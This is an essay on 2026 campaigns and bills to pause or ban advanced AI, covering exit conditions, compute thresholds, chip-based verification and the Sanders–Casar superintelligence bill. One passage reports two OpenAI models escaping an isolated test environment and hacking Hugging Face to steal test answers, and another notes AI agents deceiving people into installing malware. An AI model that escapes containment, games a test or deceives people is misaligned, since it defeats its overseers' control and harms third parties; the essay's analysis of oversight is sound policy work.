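Ball argues that lifting the prohibition would require someone to show that superintelligence can be safe, which nobody can learn by speculating. "You have to actually build the thing to some extent", he said, and test it in a constrained setting. Because the law forbids building it, he argues, governments would have to authorise a special group to do the research. That group would have a monopoly, perhaps a global one, on the most powerful technology in the world, and Ball thinks this monopoly could be dangerous too.

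Ball had made the same point in writing when the statement appeared. According to thezvi, he said he would have kept quiet about a call never to build superintelligence, and that "until proven safe" was the part that worried him. Kokotajlo was surprised, because he assumed the condition was there to win over people like Ball. Thezvi suspects that Ball would have objected to a permanent ban as well. Still, an exit condition that may have been meant as a compromise became Ball's main objection.

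Tegmark replied that a law needn't mention superintelligence. It could require companies to show independent experts that a system won't escape human control or help terrorists make biological weapons, and let the companies work out how. His best example was nuclear power. He said that before a company may start building a reactor, it must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is less than one in 10,000 years.

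The reactor example doesn't fully meet Ball's objection, because engineers understand the physics well enough to do the safety calculations before they build anything. Nobody can do comparable calculations for a neural network. Medicines, Tegmark's other example, come closer to Ball's position, since a company has to make a drug before it can test it. Regulators then stop the company from releasing the drug to the public until it has passed trials on a few people. Ball also pointed out that Tegmark was now describing a licensing regime rather than a ban, and Tegmark didn't dispute it.

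One of Ball's critics answered the monopoly point by saying that governments ban unsafe technologies without concentrating power in one body. A text could allow several licensed laboratories to do contained research under the same inspectors. Ball would probably still worry about who appoints the inspectors.

A July 2026 incident made the "constrained setting" harder to take for granted. Two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. One was an internal research model that OpenAI says it never intended to release. Ball said in the debate that he didn't think a company would release a model that looked able to overthrow the government. He may be right, but this research model did damage without being released. A halt on releases alone would not have covered it, so the text has to include containment standards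 that apply before training starts.

Ball is right that "until proven safe" is a poor way to write the condition. As he pointed out, regulators ask an aircraft maker to show that a plane's parts meet particular standards, not to prove that it will never crash. Exit conditions can work the same way. A staged version might read, "Nobody may train a larger model until inspectors have certified the largest one that exists." This lets researchers build and test one step at a time without giving any single group a monopoly. Many existential-risk groups would dislike it, because inspectors could approve a series of models and then miss a catastrophic problem in a later one.

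He also predicted that other interests would add conditions, such as a rule that a model must not cause job losses, and use them to block technology in general. The civil-society moratorium call, with its five exit conditions, shows that he was partly right. Unions could fairly answer that job losses are a harm too. But a condition that no useful AI system could ever meet turns a pause into a ban, and the other partners should understand that before they agree to it.

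### What would Freeze AI freeze?

Irreplaceable's October walkout had 18 partners, including National Nurses United, the Women's March, Gen-Z for Change and UltraViolet, as well as Stop the AI Race and Evitable, the nonprofit of the AI researcher David Krueger. The sign-up page is written on behalf of people who won't give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives". A freeze on training new models might protect lives, but software that companies already sell threatens careers and privacy, and data centers threaten backyards.

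The group's longer texts don't settle the matter. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* aims to bring the coalition together in 2027 to develop a shared federal agenda, have every politician endorse "a say, a stake, and a slowdown" in 2028, and have binding regulations in force by 1 January 2030. On its home page, Irreplaceable explains the slowdown as preventing the development of systems that pose existential risks. The organisation therefore describes its goal as a freeze, a slowdown and a ban on certain systems, and its slogan includes "now" although its plan ends in just over three years.

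Organisers could defend starting with the slogan, because people who turn out for it can then help write the agenda. That would give nurses and environmentalists more say than signing somebody else's text. But a senator may reply to the slogan before the agenda exists. Randall Forsberg had a four-page explanation of the nuclear freeze before anybody marched for it, and even then the campaign never agreed on one detailed version.

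By 30 November the nuclear comparison was part of the campaign's public image. Semafor reported that day on a new campaign by a group "seeking to freeze AI development", and Rothman mocked the comparison the next day. "Freeze AI development" is narrower than "Freeze AI", because a freeze on development would leave existing products on sale.

### What inspectors could count

Forsberg's freeze covered testing, production and deployment, and Lovely recommends its simplicity to AI campaigners. But the three terms work badly if copied word for word.

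| In the nuclear freeze | Nearest equivalent in AI | The difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Testing models | Tests are how anyone would find out whether the halt can end |
| Production | Training runs | They happen indoors, on chips that also run ordinary services |
| Deployment | Release to customers, or use inside the company | Internal use is hard to see from outside |
| Missiles and bombers | Chips and data centres | Better software gets more out of the same chips |
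| Repairs and identical replacements, which the freeze allowed | Security fixes to existing models | A fix can also make a model more capable |

Nuclear negotiators faced a similar problem. Warheads are small and easy to hide, so the Cold War treaties mostly counted missiles, silos and bombers instead. This worked well enough that the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty while each other's inspectors watched. Chips are the obvious thing to count for AI. The most advanced ones come from very few factories, and a large data centre shows up in satellite pictures and on the electricity grid.

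Chips are a worse stand-in than missiles, however, because companies now own enough chips to reach a training threshold easily. If a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and manages 40 per cent of that in practice, 3,000 chips would reach a limit of 10^25 operations, the figure in Sanders and Casar's bill, in about 96 days. With 100,000 chips, it would take less than three days, so inspectors who visit every month could miss the whole run. They would need records from the chips or somebody permanently on site.

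A fixed computing limit also becomes looser as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, then after two years a company could stay under 10^25 and build a model that would have needed almost 9 × 10^25 at the start. This has already happened on a smaller scale. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, beat the original GPT-4 on standard tests, and outside estimates put its training at about a third of 10^25. The demand can partly address this by letting experts lower the limit every year. It should also count all the computing that went into a model, including the computing used for any earlier models it was built from, so that a company can't avoid the limit by splitting a run into pieces.

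Inspectors could not count improvements in training methods, because a better method can fit in an email. AI systems that do AI research make this harder, since they improve methods faster and are useful long before anybody starts a large training run. Aguirre wants governments to halt recursive self-improvement in particular, but it is hard to define which work counts. Anthropic reported in June that its models were already writing the large majority of the code merged into its own codebase (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A total ban on AI in AI research would therefore stop ordinary programming at companies like Anthropic. A narrower rule could require a named person to approve each training run and keep a log of what the AI systems had contributed, but a company could comply by appointing someone who approves everything.

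Current proposals for verification mostly start with the chips:

- Governments would keep a register of advanced chips and track who buys them, which is also the basis of Team Human's plan.
- Chips would store occasional snapshots of the model they are training, so that inspectors could compare these with the developer's own account of the run.
- Inspectors would visit large data centres.
- Staff who reported violations would have legal protection, which matters most for research that leaves no trace on the electricity grid.

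No working international system yet exists to verify a pause. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by AI company employees, states that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". These employees would be subject to any inspections, and some may prefer a long study to a quick halt, but they know better than most outsiders what a company could hide. The 2023 pause letter called for a "public and verifiable" pause but gave labs and governments no method for verifying it.

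### From a slogan to a bill

Sanders and Casar had to answer most of the six questions, because a slogan is too vague to enforce as a criminal law. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe the text that the two lawmakers unveiled on 23 September.

| Question | The bill's answer |
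| --- | --- |
| What stops? | Superintelligence permanently, and work on "advanced AI" for a time |
| Above which threshold? | 10^25 operations of training for advanced AI |
| Who is bound? | Any person or company in the United States, with treaties to follow |
| Who checks? | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a board of expert advisers |
| When does it end? | When the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules |
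| What happens afterwards? | Companies that build or sell advanced AI need a charter, submit plans before development and get approval before release |

The definition of superintelligence changed in less than three weeks. Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under that wording, a prosecutor might have argued that some chatbots were already illegal. In the bill, as Stan reports it, a system has to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. The Future of Life Institute's press release uses similar wording but requires the system to outperform all humans, while the bill compares it with human performance in general. A system that was better than an average person at most things, but worse than experts, might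 count under the bill but not under the institute's definition.

The other half of the definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can test for that directly, so the sponsors added what Roll Call calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and self-modification. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that show them, while Stan writes that the summary lists self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters because AI agents have already tried to trick people into installing malicious software, so if deception alone triggered a ban, the bill would reach well beyond superintelligence.

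The 1994 US federal ban on "assault weapons" named particular models and listed features, such as a bayonet mount. This made it possible to enforce a ban on something hard to define, but manufacturers responded by selling rifles without the listed features. AI companies would have the same incentive with a list of precursors, so it would be important for a department to be able to update the list.

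The exit condition is easy to check, which is rare among these texts, but it would end the pause once officials had offices and rules, even if nobody had learned how to control the systems. A president who disliked the pause would have a good reason to staff the department quickly with people who write lenient rules. Existential-risk groups might therefore prefer the Statement's vague conditions. Present-harm groups would want to know whether the rules would cover jobs and discrimination, since all the precursors in these reports concern catastrophic risks.

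The sponsors also lost at least one endorsement because their demand was specific. The Alliance for Secure AI praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call. In November the same group went to court to stop five companies from developing new models, so it did not object to a halt in principle. Cappelletti quotes two AI company employees who were more supportive, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind.

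Earlier that year Sanders had proposed a halt on something anybody can count. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes legislation that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". What must stop is clear, but people could argue for years about when the halt should end, since every member of Congress could claim that a favoured bill safeguards the public. The draft that Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) released also quoted the pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence as calls from experts. This may be the best use of a broad statement in lawmaking, to give the reasons for a bill whose operative clauses cover something inspectors can find.

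The data-centre bill had a number and a committee on the day Sanders introduced it, but Roll Call reported that the superintelligence bill was still unnumbered when he and Casar unveiled it. Unpassed bills lapse when the outgoing Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs. A coalition could ask them to change the definitions and the exit condition before they do.

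Legislators will have easier bills to choose from. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, two representatives from different parties introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct a federal agency to publish standards for deploying AI agents safely, according to Common Dreams. The standards are voluntary, so companies could ignore them. In Britain, ControlAI has backed a parallel attempt to ban superintelligence and is working with legislators in other countries, according to Pinsent Masons. A British ban would apply to anyone developing AI in Britain, but most of the companies that campaigners worry about currently develop it elsewhere.

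### Concession or dilution

*Pacing the Frontier* came out on 28 July 2026, about a week after the Hugging Face break-in became public. More than 1,200 people signed it by Nolan's count, including Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. In September Amodei went further and called on companies to coordinate a slowdown, which Elon Musk and Sam Altman supported.

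Campaigners can reasonably see this as a concession. In 2023 Amodei and Altman signed a one-sentence statement about extinction risk and kept developing AI. Three years later they accepted that the frontier could and perhaps should move more slowly, which is the principle behind every proposed halt. No company can easily slow down alone, because its rivals would overtake it. If the executives mean what they say, asking for government-backed verification is the sensible first step, and a treaty would need the same verification tools. Whether or not they mean it, opponents of a halt can no longer dismiss the idea as something only outsiders want.

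The July statement shows how a demand can lose its substance. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". It is addressed to the US government, whose president has rejected international control of AI, so the signatories may never have to do anything. Yet within three weeks, Watson (2026) wrote in *The Perils of Pausing AI* that AI's biggest supporters and critics seemed to agree that companies should stop pushing the frontier. A reader could easily conclude that campaigners had already won.

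The companies may also have wanted predictable rules from a neutral body, whether or not they feared extinction. Nolan reports that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting models under few published rules. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay a full release. The episode also shows that the US government can take an advanced model out of use when it wants to.

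Several signs would help to tell a concession from a dilution.

**A company gives something up.** After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. This was a real sacrifice, but it affected one model and came after an accident. Delaying a planned model that had caused no accident would be much better evidence.

**Someone other than the company judges whether the condition has been met.** A promise to pause does little if the company that made it also decides when it applies. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and says none of them took meaningful steps to keep its promise. OpenAI's policy sets a "critical" level of risk at which it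 would pause development. Several outside experts told Fortune that the July break-in may have crossed that level, but OpenAI hadn't confirmed whether it had.

**The condition is one that somebody could meet.** In March 2026, Stop the AI Race protested outside Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI with a single demand, that every chief executive publicly commit to pausing if every other lab does the same (SFist, 2026). This is easy to check, because an executive either makes the commitment or doesn't. It is also easy to grant, because one lab's refusal releases all the others from having to pause. The September calls came close to granting it, and they did not by themselves stop any training run. The group would have done better to name the labs that had to agree and a date for the pause to begin.

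**A good demand keeps its strength in formal settings.** By 12 September the executives were asking for a slower pace. On 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council with Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. In Aguirre's account, they called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. A slower pace may have come up in the speeches, but it isn't in that account, and a diplomat working from it would start with testing standards.

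**The company backs a particular text.** The OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff who endorsed Sanders and Casar's bill did so as individuals, and Scholz made clear he wasn't speaking for his employer. A company that supported a bill with a threshold and an inspector, and told its lobbyists to do the same, would be taking a risk that the July statement didn't require.

On this evidence, the companies have conceded part of the argument but given up very little of their freedom to act. Campaigners can cite the concession in speeches and in court without treating the demand as met, if they have said beforehand what would meet it. They can do this in two short passages of a supporting document. The first lists responses that would not end the campaign, such as a voluntary pledge, a commission of inquiry, or a pause that each company can end by itself. The second sets out how the coalition can accept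 an offer, for example by a two-thirds vote of member organisations, so that no single partner can announce a victory the others haven't agreed to.
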